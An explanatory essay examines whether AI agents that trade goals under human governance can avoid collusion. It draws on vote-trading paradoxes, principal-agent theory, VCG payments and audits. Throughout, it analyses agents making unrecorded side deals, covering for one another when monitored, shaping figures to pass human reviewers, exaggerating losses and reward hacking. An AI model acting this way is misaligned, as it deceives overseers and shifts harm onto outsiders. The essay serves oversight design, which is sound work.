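# Can governed AI agents trade goals without colluding against human oversight?

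## What goal trading among governed AI agents is, and what would count as collusion

Goal trading is a form of bargaining among artificial intelligence (AI) agents that have different goals but have to make a decision together. One agent accepts a loss on its own goal, and another compensates it, at once or later. Humans write the rules for these deals, keep a record of them and can stop one. Trading is meant to get past deadlock. When every agent pursues only its own goal, each has a reason to block what the others propose, or else the strongest prevails. As in human commerce, the danger is that the agents may make deals at the expense of somebody who is not part of them, and may make some that the people in charge never see.

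### Agents, principals and the governance layer

Most current AI agents run on a large language model, a program that learns to produce text by training on vast amounts of it. Other software turns the model's output into actions, such as sending a message or changing a file, and feeds the results back to the model. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe this as a loop in which the agent plans a step, acts with its tools, observes what happened and starts again. The loop lets an agent try an approach, find that it failed and try another without a human approving each step, unlike a chatbot that answers one question and stops.

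An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The governance layer is everything outside the agents through which humans constrain them: rules, records, checks and powers of intervention. An agent may misread an instruction in its prompt, the text that sets its task, or weigh it against other instructions. But a system outside the agent can withhold payment until the work passes inspection, regardless of how the agent interprets its instructions. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for a governed economy of agents, includes an experiment on this contrast. One configuration only explains the benefits of long-term cooperation in a prompt and lets the agents make proposals and vote. The fullest configuration enforces contracts, holds budgets in escrow and ties rewards to reputation, although a fixed decision model stands in for its panel of human adjudicators.

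The common technical standards for connecting agents do not include a governance layer, so anyone who wants one has to build it. Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, checked five of these standards for six functions: membership, structured debate, voting, preservation of minority views, referral to a human, and a log from which an auditor could replay a decision. None of the five provided voting, preservation of minority views, or referral to a human. Two provided part of an audit log, and three provided none. The comparison covers only what the specifications spell out, so a developer could still send governance messages over the same standards. Kang and Diponegoro found that nobody had proposed a governance extension for the standard best suited to one.

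### The Goal Trade Proposal

The only detailed design for goal trading found so far is *Multi-Agent Goal Negotiation and the Economy of Meaning* (2025), by an independent author who writes as kanaria007 and whose Hugging Face profile lists no organisation. It is a first draft, numbered 0.1, and supplements a larger set of specifications by the same author. kanaria007 labels the draft "non-normative", meaning that it explores an idea and sets no requirements.

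The design starts from a score for each agent's goal. Every goal needs a measure on which lower is better, such as expected flood damage. The score of an action is the expected value of that measure under a baseline, typically the status quo, minus its expected value under the action, on a normalised scale:

$$\text{score}_g(a) = \text{normalise}\big(E[M_g \mid \text{baseline}] - E[M_g \mid a]\big)$$

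Here $g$ is the goal, $M_g$ its measure and $a$ the action. Suppose a city expects 10 million euros of flood damage with its gates as they are and 4 million with one gate partly closed. Before scaling, the difference is 6 million euros in favour of partly closing the gate. Scores are positive for an improvement on the baseline and negative for a loss. An agent with several goals gets a list of scores. The draft does not yet specify a scaling method, so 0.30 of travel delay may not be as serious as 0.30 of flood risk.

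The worked example has three agents in one city. FloodCore tries to reduce flooding, TrafficCore tries to reduce travel delays, and HealthCore tries to maintain access to hospitals. They consider one joint action, closing gate 12 partway and sending traffic through sectors 8 and 9. A Goal Trade Proposal names the action and the participants, and lists the effect each participant will accept, what it offers, and what it requires.

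| Agent | Effect on its goals | Condition for accepting | Part in the compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FloodCore | flood risk +0.70, damage +0.20 | at least +0.60 on flood risk | promises TrafficCore support in the recovery after the flood |
| TrafficCore | travel delay −0.30, fairness −0.05 | no worse than −0.35 on travel delay | requires that promise, with a probability of at least 0.95 |
| HealthCore | hospital access +0.10, emergency response time +0.05 | no worse than 0 on hospital access | none |

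A rule that always puts flood safety first would also close the gate, and more simply, but kanaria007 objects that it hides the burden it repeatedly places on TrafficCore. Giving every agent a veto or a fixed voting weight would not let TrafficCore accept congestion today in return for priority next week.

Before the trade takes effect, the governance layer checks it against the floors. A floor is a minimum level of safety or fairness, such as a limit on flood risk, that no trade may breach, whatever the compensation. If the trade passes, the system logs it as a contract and records in an obligation ledger that FloodCore owes TrafficCore support. During the recovery, a second joint action might fulfill part of that obligation by shortening travel delays while keeping FloodCore above its safety floors.

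The ledger in the example does not put a number on the debt; it says only that FloodCore owes "some recovery support". The draft also does not settle who would estimate the 0.95 probability. These gaps are forgivable in a sketch, but they matter for collusion. If a debt has no stated size, an auditor cannot tell a fair repayment from an overpayment, and agents could use an overpayment to hide a favour.

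Usually several actions compete, and the draft gives a procedure for choosing among them:

1. Score each candidate action for every agent, and discard it if any agent's scores breach a floor.
2. Try to assemble a Goal Trade Proposal. Discard the action if any agent refuses terms, or if the proposal fails a check on ethics and fairness.
3. Give each surviving action a total. This is the sum of all the agents' scores, with a weight for each agent, less a penalty for unfairness (such as the same agent losing repeatedly) and a charge for complicated deals.
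4. Choose from the top of the ranking.

The floors take priority, so in principle bargaining power cannot shift them. Above the floors, the outcome depends heavily on the weights, which somebody has to choose. With equal weights, the gate closure totals 0.90 − 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.70 before deductions. Tripling the weight on TrafficCore's −0.35 reduces that total to zero.

The procedure also accounts only for the agents on its list. The diverted cars will pass through sectors 8 and 9, where people presumably live, but no agent in the example has those residents as its principal. The effect on them might show up in TrafficCore's fairness score, which falls by 0.05, but the proposal attaches no condition to that score, and only a fairness floor would protect them. These residents are outsiders to the trade, meaning people who are affected by it but are not party to it.

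The speed of trading limits what human supervisors can do about this. Finding the best combination of actions and trades is a computationally hard problem in general, so a working system would use approximations. As an illustration, kanaria007 suggests tens of candidate actions, a handful of agents, and 100 to 500 milliseconds for each routine decision. No official can approve trades at that pace. People would instead exercise control by setting floors and weights beforehand, stopping exceptional cases, and reading the record afterwards.

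### Three defences and an untested design

kanaria007 expects that agents may try to abuse the scheme, for instance by misreporting how an action affects their goals, and lists collusion among the threats. The case in view is a group of agents that trade repeatedly in ways that push costs onto a third. The draft proposes three defences. A pattern-learning program would search past trades for signs such as the same pair always gaining at another's expense. Fairness rules would limit how often any one agent or group of people can come off worse. Policy would restrict which agents may trade with each other at all.

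All three safeguards are sensible, and all three rely on the trade record. The pattern search examines that record, and the restrictions on trading partners apply to deals made through the official channel. The fairness rules reach a little further, because a group's repeated losses may show up in the outcomes even when the deal that caused them isn't logged. The draft does not discuss agents that make deals among themselves without recording them. The author acknowledges that its list of threats is incomplete.

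A second problem with the pattern search is that the same program also learns which pairs of agents trade often and successfully, and proposes turning their deals into standard templates. In the city example, it would detect that FloodCore keeps winning in storms and TrafficCore keeps being repaid afterwards, and would suggest making that exchange routine. The design is meant to produce stable pairs that regularly exchange favours, but this is also roughly what an investigator of collusion would look for. People review the program's proposals before they take effect, but the draft gives them no test for telling useful trading from collusion.

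kanaria007 claims no strong game-theoretic guarantees. The draft leaves for later work whether agents would do best by reporting their true scores, whether the procedure would find every trade that benefits someone and harms nobody, and whether the resulting deals would be stable, meaning that no agent could gain by changing its behaviour alone. Searches found no working software for the Goal Trade Proposal and no test of it, though either may exist. kanaria007 was still publishing drafts on related subjects in 2026, including one on keeping societies of autonomous game characters within set limits.

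*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness"* (2025) re-ran a set of multi-party negotiation games between language models. In many scenarios, a single agent working alone reached results comparable to those of several agents negotiating. If that also holds for goal trading, a city that owns all its agents might do as well with one planner that sees every goal, and it would then have no trades to monitor.

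The case for trading is stronger where no such planner can exist. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) gives the example of scientific research, where agents that work for different organisations and require the same resources would need some way to compensate one another. Those organisations may not want to disclose their goals to a common planner or obey one. But goal trading is also harder to govern in these cases, because separate organisations are harder to supervise together than the departments of one city.

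### Unwanted cooperation

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides the failures of multi-agent systems into three kinds. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate where people would like them to. In collusion, agents cooperate where people would rather they didn't. Goal trading is a remedy for conflict, and the question is whether it also leads to collusion.

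Collusion has no universal definition. Hammond and colleagues summarise its general usage as secretive cooperation between two or more parties at the expense of others, and the classic examples also break a law, rule or ethical standard. For AI, they use a wider definition, "unwanted cooperation between AI systems", for several reasons. It is hard to ascribe intent to a basic trading program, and existing law may not cover what agents do. Lawyers and economists distinguish explicit collusion, in which the parties communicate, from tacit collusion, in which they do not, but that distinction may not hold for agents that communicate very differently from humans. Two agents can even coordinate without exchanging messages, because of a common cause. Finally, agents whose interests do not conflict at all can still cooperate in ways that people do not want, which Hammond and colleagues call joint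 misalignment.

The word "unwanted" makes this definition weak, because people want different things. Reid and colleagues point out that when pricing agents keep prices high together, the sellers who deployed them usually gain and the customers pay more. They instead define collusion as agents finding a way to coordinate that serves their individual goals and that the shared agreement prohibits. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) reports a third definition, from Foxabbott and colleagues in 2023, which is based on harm. Under this definition, agents collude against a victim if they act to benefit jointly at the victim's expense. It requires neither secrecy nor intention, since the harm is the same without them. The 2026 paper adds the requirement that the agents communicate, explicitly or implicitly.

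The choice of definition changes which agreements count as collusion. Suppose FloodCore and TrafficCore record a trade that sends traffic past the same houses in every storm. Once the debt is paid, both agents are better off, the residents are worse off, and no rule forbids the trade. This is collusion under the harm-based definition but not under the rule-based one. Now suppose the two agents agree, without recording it, to present their figures in a way that gets their plans past a human reviewer. They have broken the rules even if nobody is worse off that day, but it is hard to explain why this matters under a definition that requires harm.

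Both cases defeat something people wanted from the system, so a workable definition of collusion should cover both. Collusion is cooperation among agents that defeats the purpose or the rules their principals set, including rules that several principals have agreed on. But the two cases raise different concerns, and we can learn little about one from evidence about the other.

The first worry is recorded trades that harm outsiders. The agents hide nothing, and the log shows who traded what and on which terms, but perhaps nobody has measured how the trade affected outsiders. Better floors, or someone to speak for the outsiders, could in principle address this problem even if the agents never change.

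The second worry is joint action outside the governance layer. Agents might make side agreements that even a complete log of official trades would miss, cover for one another when monitored, or work together to escape a restriction. Hammond and colleagues stress the importance of this worry because many promising methods for keeping advanced AI safe have one AI system check another, and depend on the two not cooperating against the people who rely on them.

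### Why permitted deals and collusion look alike

Agents collude using the same abilities they use to cooperate, so a developer cannot remove the abilities that allow collusion and still keep cooperation. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) notes that communication and coordination let agents combine their capabilities on shared tasks, and in competitive settings also let some agents team up against the rest.

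Goal trading and collusion can also look alike. A goal trade requires an agent to act against its immediate goal in exchange for a later return in another form. Suppose an auditor sees only that TrafficCore accepted a loss of 0.30 on travel delay. If the obligation ledger has a matching entry, the loss is one half of a legitimate trade. Otherwise, it could be a mistake, deference to a rule that puts flood safety first, or part of an unrecorded exchange of favours. The action is the same in every case, so the auditor has to distinguish them by history and purpose, using records that the agents themselves help to create.

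A faction within a team of agents can also collude, and to an overseer this looks like teamwork. *Colosseum* (2026) studies collusion in fully cooperative settings, where all the agents are supposed to serve a common objective, and notes that the nature of the setting changes once some agents have hidden objectives.

An overseer cannot distinguish goal trading from collusion by the agents' conduct alone. At a minimum, the overseer also needs a measurement of what happened to outsiders, an estimate of what each agent would have done without the deal, and some assurance that the record is complete. How much of this an overseer can get depends on who controls the agents.

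### How control weakens across organisations

Reid and colleagues, in a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, sort systems of agents into three tiers by the minimum common governance that binds any two interacting agents.

Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent, sets their objectives and permissions, and can inspect, monitor or stop any of them. This is the most favourable setting for a trade record, since the organisation that writes the rules also holds all the logs. Oversight is still limited, because agents can act faster than human reviewers can follow, and the information needed to reconstruct a decision may be spread across several agents' separate histories.

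Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment under an agreed framework, and each governs only its own agents. Each organisation keeps its own logs unless the parties build a way to combine them, and none can look inside another's agents. Nor can one party undo a commitment by itself once the other side has acted on it. If collusion profits the colluding agents' own principals, those principals have little reason to look for it, so Reid and colleagues conclude that the shared agreement has to make the safeguards compulsory.

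In open environments, agents may know nothing about the counterparties they meet, and no central authority oversees either side. Governance exists only where participants voluntarily adopt common standards, so agents should distrust others by default. An organisation can restrict its agent to a narrow set of actions, or let it deal only with agents that verifiably follow the same standards. The identity registers and reputation systems needed for the second option are still immature. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources writes in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) that organisations have "progressively less control over the systems their agents are part of".

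The city example may not belong in the top tier, even though it involves one city, one ledger and one set of floors. kanaria007 introduces the design with cities whose transport, power and hospitals have different owners, and with networks that span companies and jurisdictions. Reid and colleagues count any unit of governing authority as an organisation, down to a division or a team. If the flood and traffic departments answer to different managers with different targets, their agents are in a small federation, with the diverging interests that make collusion worth attempting.

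Deployment has mostly been cautious so far. In consultations with Australian industry up to mid-2026, Reid and colleagues found that organisations had many agents but rarely connected them deliberately, and that agents facing the public worked within tight limits. Goal trades between organisations would go well beyond this. In an open environment, the obligation ledger may be unreliable, because no common authority keeps it and an agent that owes a favour may be able to avoid the obligation by returning under a new identity.

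## What bargaining theory says about trades that harm outsiders

Agents that trade goals can all end up worse off even if they record every deal, report every effect honestly and wish one another no harm. This can happen whenever each deal benefits the agents who make it but does greater harm to someone else.

### Three honest trades

Suppose that agents A, B and C trade in pairs, and that each pair makes one trade. A trade is worth +2 to each of its parties and −5 to the agent left out. The running balances are:

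| After the trade between | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | +2 | +2 | −5 | −1 |
| A and C | +4 | −3 | −3 | −2 |
| B and C | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |

Each agent gains 2 from each of its own two trades and loses 5 from the trade between the other two, so all three finish at −1. Yet no agent made a mistake. C was at −5 when it traded with A, and the deal raised it to −3. B and C then traded, and both rose from −3 to −1. A would not have avoided a loss by refusing to trade, since B and C would still have traded and left A at −5. Whatever the others do, an agent that cares only about its own score does better by accepting the next deal.

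With more agents, smaller harms to outsiders are enough to leave everyone worse off. If each pair among three agents makes one trade worth 2 to each party, all three end up worse off only when each trade harms the outsider by more than 4. With ten agents, each is a party to nine trades and an outsider to thirty-six, so all ten end up worse off when each trade harms each outsider by more than 0.5. A harm of that size would be easy to overlook in any single deal.

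### The paradox of vote trading

Political scientists know this structure from legislatures, where members trade votes on one bill for votes on another. In the 1960s the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock defended the practice, because it lets members give up influence where they care little and gain it where they care a lot. Riker and Brams (1973), in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, replied with a case in which it hurts everyone. Casella and Macé (2020), in *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?*, a review of the theory, set out the numbers. Three voters decide six proposals by majority, and each proposal is worth this much to each voter if it passes:

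| | X | Y | W | Z | T | V | Total if all pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | +3 | +3 | +2 | −4 | −4 | +2 | +2 |
| Voter 2 | +2 | −4 | −4 | +2 | +3 | +3 | +2 |
| Voter 3 | −4 | +2 | +3 | +3 | +2 | −4 | +2 |

Without trading, every proposal passes by two votes to one and every voter gets 2. Now suppose voter 2 agrees to vote against X if voter 3 votes against Y, so both proposals fail. Voter 2 gives up a gain of 2 on X but avoids a loss of 4 on Y, for a net gain of 2. Voter 3 also gains 2, while voter 1, who wanted both proposals, loses 6. Voters 1 and 2 then make a similar trade on W and Z, and voters 1 and 3 on T and V, with the same gains for the traders and the same loss for the third voter. Every proposal has now failed and every voter has 0. This is the example of A, B and C with a slightly larger harm to the third voter.

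Riker and Brams thought that occasional vote trading probably benefits society, and that the paradox arises when everybody trades systematically. This is a concern for kanaria007's design, which would make successful deals routine.

A similar loss can occur without trading if somebody controls how issues reach the vote. Casella and Macé describe a result by Câmara and Eguia in which three voters each gain 3 from one issue and lose 2 from each of the other two. Voted on separately, every issue fails by two votes to one. But an agenda setter can cut the issues in half and pair the halves into three bills, so that each bill gives two voters +0.5 and the third −2. All three bills pass, and every voter ends at −1. In a goal-trading system, the software that assembles proposals would hold this power, and the losses could occur even if nobody deliberately misused it.

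### When trades help

Later research has looked for conditions under which trading does more good than harm. One idea is to let groups of any size trade, instead of only pairs. Casella and Macé report a proof that some sequence of trades then always leads to a stable arrangement, and that this arrangement is Pareto optimal, meaning nobody can gain without somebody else losing.

Pareto optimality does little to protect outsiders, though. In the voting example, suppose voters 2 and 3 follow their first trade with another between themselves, on W and V. Casella and Macé note that the result is stable. Voters 2 and 3 now have 5 each, voter 1 has −8, and the total has dropped from 6 to 2. No further trade can fix this, because any change that helps voter 1 would leave voter 2 or voter 3 worse off.

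Foresight does not reliably help either. Casella and Macé review work by Casella and Palfrey in which voters look ahead to where a chain of trades will end. Under the definition of foresight used in that work, there may be no path to a stable arrangement. More capable agents would therefore not necessarily get better results by trading.

Trading does work well in one model, by Xefteris and Ziros. In it, the outcome shifts in proportion to the votes on each side instead of flipping at a majority, and any bystander is as likely to gain from a trade as to lose the same amount. The effects on bystanders cancel out on average, so nobody expects to lose. A city could perhaps meet the first condition, since a floodgate can close partway. The second is harder to believe, because the people living along a diversion route lose from the trade in every storm.

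The most encouraging results in the review come from schemes without trading between voters. Under storable votes, each member has a fixed stock of votes to spread over a series of decisions and can spend several on the ones that matter most to them. An agent could give way today to have more say next week, which is much of the purpose of goal trading, without making a deal with another agent. Casella and Macé report gains over majority rule in both theory and experiments, but they do not claim full efficiency. Two agents could still coordinate how they spend their votes, but the scheme would not require them to build up a history of mutual favours.

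### Would floors catch it?

Suppose the governance layer rejects any trade that costs any agent more than a set amount. With a limit of 4, it rejects all three trades between A, B and C, and nobody loses. With a limit of 6, it approves all three. This rule can work, but only if the limit is tight, and any goal trade requires some agent to take a loss. Many small trades can also add up to the same harm. If each pair makes ten trades worth +0.2 to each party and −0.5 to the outsider, all three agents end at −1, though no trade comes near either limit.

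A limit on accumulated losses does little better. The lowest balance in the sequence is C's −5, right after the first trade. Any limit loose enough to allow that trade also allows the next two, which leave everyone at −1.

The draft's defences against collusion would miss the problem too. Each agent loses once and gains twice, which would not trigger the fairness rules, and no pair trades more than once, so the pattern search would find nothing. Restricting who may trade with whom can make the outcome less fair. If B and C may not trade with each other, A finishes at +4 and B and C finish at −3 each.

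Adding up everyone's scores, including the outsider's, does expose the loss. Each trade totals 2 + 2 − 5 = −1, which is worse than doing nothing. kanaria007's procedure ranks actions by a weighted sum of this kind, so it would reject these trades if doing nothing were among the candidates and all weights were equal. But if the outsider's weight were less than 0.8 times the traders' weights, the procedure would rank the trade above doing nothing. The draft's usual baseline, the status quo, also moves after every trade. Measured from that baseline, the deal between B and C improves each of their scores by 2. Someone has to keep the original baseline to see that all three are worse off.

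Another solution is to bring C into the deal. The draft drops an action if any agent on its list refuses terms, so if A and B had to list C, C could refuse or demand at least 5 in compensation. A and B together gain only 4, so they could not meet that demand. *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes* (2017) makes the general point that vote trading harms third parties when there are no "full Coasian bargains", in which everyone affected can negotiate and pay.

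Giving everyone a veto over trades also blocks some good deals. Casella and Macé discuss a market, modelled by Philipson and Snyder, in which a manager buys votes from the majority only if every majority member agrees to sell, and splits the payment equally among them. Suppose three members gain 1, 1 and 5 from a proposal, and two others lose 4 each. The proposal does more harm than good, because the losses total 8 and the gains total 7. But the member who gains 5 will not sell for less than 5, so the manager would have to pay all three sellers 5 each, or 15 in total. The losers would pay at most 8, so the deal fails and the proposal passes.

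An outsider also needs a veto over the trade itself, because agents can trade away a veto over decisions. Uslaner and Davis (*The Paradox of Vote Trading*, 1975) found that the paradox persists when proposals need unanimous support.

### When people are the outsiders

All these remedies assume that the outsider has an agent, or at least a score. Residents beside a diversion route may have neither. Without an agent, they cannot refuse terms, and a sum of scores leaves out any effects on them that nobody measures.

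Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why harm tends to fall where it isn't measured. Their opening example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear expression, which the tests don't cover.

The formal version concerns a building contractor who divides time between attention to detail, $t_1$, which nobody can measure, and finishing on schedule, $t_2$, which the client can measure with some error. The job is worth $B(t_1, t_2)$ to the client, and nothing at all if the contractor pays no attention to detail. The contractor's pay is

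$$\alpha x + \beta,$$

where $x$ is measured punctuality, $\alpha$ the bonus rate and $\beta$ a fixed fee. An hour is equally tiring on either task. If the bonus rate is positive, the contractor therefore spends every hour on punctuality, and the job is worthless. If it is zero, the contractor has no reason to favour either task and will divide the time as the client asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best bonus rate is exactly zero, even for a contractor who does not mind risk.

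The proof relies on a contractor who will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. It is unclear whether AI agents resemble this contractor, and the advice would not work for a goal-trading system anyway, because such a system cannot run without scores. Holmstrom and Milgrom also argue that an employer can use constraints instead of incentives where performance is hard to measure, and this remedy applies better to goal trading. For example, a city that cannot measure how heavy traffic affects a residential street can close that street to diverted traffic.

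Bargaining probably makes the problem worse. When two agents bargain over how to divide a loss, both do better if they can shift it onto something that neither agent's score measures. Suppose TrafficCore can cut its delay loss from 0.30 to 0.10 by sending cars past a school. It then needs less compensation from FloodCore. Neither agent's score includes the danger to the children, so the trade record omits the main harm even though it covers everything the agents scored, and does so accurately.

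Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning to AI. In their model an agent spreads limited effort over $N$ aspects of quality, of which its evaluation covers only $K$. An aspect matters to the principal with weight $w_i$, and the evaluation rewards the covered ones with weight $r_i$. The agent acts as if the weights were

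$$\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i \ \text{ if covered}, \qquad (1-\lambda)w_i \ \text{ if not},$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the evaluation drives its behaviour instead of the principal's real aims. The uncovered aspects always keep the smallest share of their true weight. Wang and Huang prove that the agent never puts more effort into them than the principal would want, and generally puts in less.

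They also prove that coverage shrinks as agents get more tools. Each pair of tools that interact adds at least one aspect that can go wrong, so the number of aspects grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If every pair interacts, 10 tools give at least 55 aspects and 20 tools give at least 210. An evaluation team that covers five aspects per tool would cover 50 of the 55, but only 100 of the 210.

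This count doesn't weight aspects by importance, so a team that covers the serious ones first may lose less than the ratio suggests. The model also has only one agent. But the number of pairs of trading agents grows in the same way as the number of pairs of tools, so measuring the side effects of trades is unlikely to be easier.

### What agents gain by misstating their goals

So far we have assumed that every score is true, but in practice agents report their own scores, and an agent may do better by misreporting them. In *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996) studied this problem for software agents that negotiate joint plans in environments where actions have side effects, so one agent can help or hinder another without meaning to.

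In one of their examples, two agents are rearranging blocks. Each could reach its own goal alone in eight moves, and together they can satisfy both goals in eight moves. If both are honest, they do four moves each, and each saves four. If one agent pretends to have an easier goal that it could reach alone in two moves, it can't reasonably be expected to do more than two moves of the joint plan, so its partner has to do six. The only arrangement that satisfies both the partner's goal and the pretended goal happens to also satisfy the real goal. The dishonest agent therefore saves six moves, while its partner saves two.

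The lie works because an agent that hides part of what it wants may still get it as a side effect of what the deceived agent does. Flood control and traffic have many such side effects. A goal-trading agent could also exaggerate its losses. If TrafficCore expects a delay loss of 0.30 but reports 0.50, it can ask for more in return.

An agent can gain by lying even when the goals conflict. In another example, the agents cooperate on a shared subgoal and then toss a coin to decide whose remaining goal to pursue. Honest agents use a fair coin, and each expects a gain of 2. If one agent pretends not to care much about the shared subgoal, it gets the coin weighted 4 to 3 in its favour. Its expected gain rises to about 2.57, and the other's falls to about 1.43.

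Zlotkin and Rosenschein could not construct rules that make honesty the best policy when goals are private, though this does not prove that no such rules exist. They also considered agents that know each other's goals but not how much each goal is worth, and designed two sets of rules, one strict and one tolerant, for declaring that worth. Neither makes honesty the best policy, because an agent does best to declare the lowest worth that still secures a deal. The sets differ when both agents declare worths too low to justify pursuing their goals alone. The strict rules then call off the deal, which discourages low declarations but prevents some good agreements. The tolerant rules let negotiation continue, which allows those agreements but can reward an agent for declaring even less.

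### Payments that make truth the best policy

Economists do have a scheme that makes honesty the best policy, at least for an agent acting alone. kanaria007 mentions it as a direction for research. Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payments, each agent reports what every possible outcome is worth to it. The organiser picks the outcome with the highest total reported value, and each agent pays for the loss that its presence causes the others. In the notation of Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, agent $n$ pays

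$$p_n = \alpha_n - \sum_{m \neq n} \hat{v}_m(x^*_m).$$

Here $\alpha_n$ is the highest total value the other agents could have had without $n$, and the sum is the total value they report for the chosen outcome $x^*$.

After this payment, agent $n$ is left with its own true value for the outcome plus the others' reported values, minus $\alpha_n$. Since $n$ has no influence on $\alpha_n$, it does best under the outcome that maximises its own true value plus the others' reports. The organiser chooses that outcome if $n$ tells the truth, so $n$ can't do better than to report honestly, whatever the others report.

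VCG would also have stopped the three trades. If A, B and C all report honestly, the organiser sees that each trade lowers the total by 1 and chooses none of them. VCG does not protect residents who submit no report.

Problems arise when agents coordinate their reports. Suppose two items are on offer. Agent 1 values the pair at 10 and has no use for one alone. Agents 2 and 3 each want one item and value it at 3.

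| Reports by agents 2 and 3 | Winner | Payments | True total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 (honest) | agent 1 | agent 1 pays 6 | 10 |
| 10 and 3 | agents 2 and 3 | agent 2 pays 7, agent 3 pays 0 | 6 |
| 10 and 10 | agents 2 and 3 | nobody pays | 6 |

When everyone is honest, agent 1 wins and pays the 6 that the others would have got from the items. If agent 2 alone exaggerates, it wins but pays 7 for something worth 3, as the theory predicts. If agents 2 and 3 both exaggerate, each one's false report reduces the other's payment to zero. The others' best total would be 10 without agent 2, and it is still 10 when agent 2 takes one item, because agent 3 claims to value the remaining item at 10. Agent 2 therefore pays nothing, and neither does agent 3, for the same reason. They gain 3 each, agent 1 loses the 4 it would have gained, and the organiser loses the 6 it would have been paid.

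Under the agreement, each conspirator risks betrayal by the other. If agent 3 reports honestly after all, it still gets its item for free and agent 2 must pay 7. The scheme therefore depends on whether agents can hold one another to a secret promise.

Ausubel and Milgrom make the same point with an example in which two radio licences are worth 2 billion dollars together to one bidder and half a billion each to two others. They add that one bidder can do this alone by registering under two names. An agent would therefore not need an accomplice in an open environment where identities are easy to create.

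The weakness disappears if every bidder treats the items as substitutes. Suppose agent 1 valued each item at 5 separately. Agents 2 and 3 could still win by both reporting 10, but each would then pay 5 for an item worth 3. However, even one bidder who needs items in combination can bring the weakness back, depending on how the other bidders value the items. Such combinations are common in a city. For example, an ambulance route with one blocked junction is less than half as useful as a clear one.

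Goal trading raises a further difficulty because it has strategic parties on both sides, whereas in an auction one seller collects the money. Ausubel and Milgrom quote William Vickrey's 1961 warning that an agency running such a two-sided market would pay out more than it received. Somebody would have to subsidise honest reporting, and the agents' scores do not yet provide a currency for that subsidy.

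### Collusion-proof rules and their assumptions

Ausubel and Milgrom show that, under weak assumptions, VCG is the only scheme that always makes honesty the best strategy, picks the most valuable outcome, and neither charges nor pays the losers. Changing the payments can protect against some coalitions, but the new scheme must give up at least one of these properties.

A core-selecting rule, for instance, sets payments so that no group of participants could do better by striking its own deal with the seller. Agents 2 and 3 would then have to pay at least 10 between them, because agent 1 was willing to pay that much, and their scheme would lose them 4. But they would also have to split a bill of 10 if they really did value the items at 10 each, and each would be tempted to understate its value so that the other paid more. *Core-Selecting Mechanisms in Electricity Markets* (2018) takes this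 approach because VCG is guaranteed to resist coalitions only in restricted settings, which generally exclude the physical constraints of a power grid.

VCG needs no changes when the restrictions hold. *On the theory and applications of mechanism design and coalitional games* (2020) includes a proof for markets in which a buyer seeks the cheapest set of suppliers. The proof requires that an extra supplier saves the buyer less when there are already more suppliers. An accomplice then makes a colluding supplier less valuable to the buyer, and suppliers who would have lost with honest bids cannot profit by changing their bids together.

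A "coalition-proof" mechanism resists only some coalitions. *Designing Coalition-Proof Reverse Auctions over Continuous Goods* (2017) and *Exploiting Weak Supermodularity for Coalition-Proof Mechanisms* (2018) both define the term as protection against groups of bidders who would have lost if honest, and against bidders who use several identities. The 2018 paper adds that no mechanism can be immune to every coalition. For example, if all the bidders inflate their prices together, no honest bid is left to undercut them. In the city example, FloodCore would usually get its way in a storm even if it were honest, so a guarantee about losing bidders would not cover a coalition that includes it.

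*Stability Scores* (2011) proposes a remedy for auctions of several slots, where colluders gain by bidding low to reduce one another's prices. The auctioneer draws a minimum price at random. Anyone who bids below their true value then risks missing out on a slot worth having, so at least one member of any coalition expects to lose and should refuse to join. The proof needs a slot for every bidder, or a modified auction that imitates this. It also fails if the other members can compensate the one who loses. That nearly rules out the remedy for goal trading, because the system is built to compensate agents for losses.

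In the auctions studied in *Collusion-proof Auction Design using Side Information* (2025), colluders under VCG bid either their true value or zero, and never win more items than they would have by bidding honestly. Collusion does substantial harm there only when the coalition is large. This is reassuring for a market with hundreds of bidders, but not for a city with three agents, where any two of them are a large coalition.

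### Auditing what agents reported

kanaria007 proposes a more direct check, which is to compare what agents said a trade would do with what it did. Agents whose reports are consistently off would lose priority or face stricter oversight, and the system would give less weight to their word.

Audits suit goal trading better than auctions because a licence's value to a bidder is partly private, whereas flood damage and travel delay can be observed. If agents 2 and 3 had to report on such a measure, claims of 10 followed by results of 3 would stand out, whether or not the agents had coordinated. The penalty must also be large enough to deter lying. If the governance layer audits one trade in ten and a lie gains an agent 3, an agent that weighs only expected gains will keep lying unless the penalty exceeds 30.

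Smaller lies are harder to tell from bad luck. Suppose TrafficCore exaggerates its losses by 0.05, while actual delays typically scatter by 0.20 around an honest forecast. The average error over $n$ trades scatters by about $0.20/\sqrt{n}$, so it takes 64 trades for the exaggeration to be twice as large as the scatter. An auditor could collect 64 cases in under a minute for routine decisions made several times a second, but it could take decades for major storms.

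The baseline is a more serious problem because an auditor can observe what followed an action but not the baseline against which the action was scored. When the gate closes and the streets stay dry, the auditor still has to estimate how much flooding an open gate would have caused, using a model that FloodCore may have supplied. The auditor also can't rely on the observations if TrafficCore runs the sensors that measure delay, because the audit would then check one of TrafficCore's reports against another.

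## What game theory says about whether secret agreements hold

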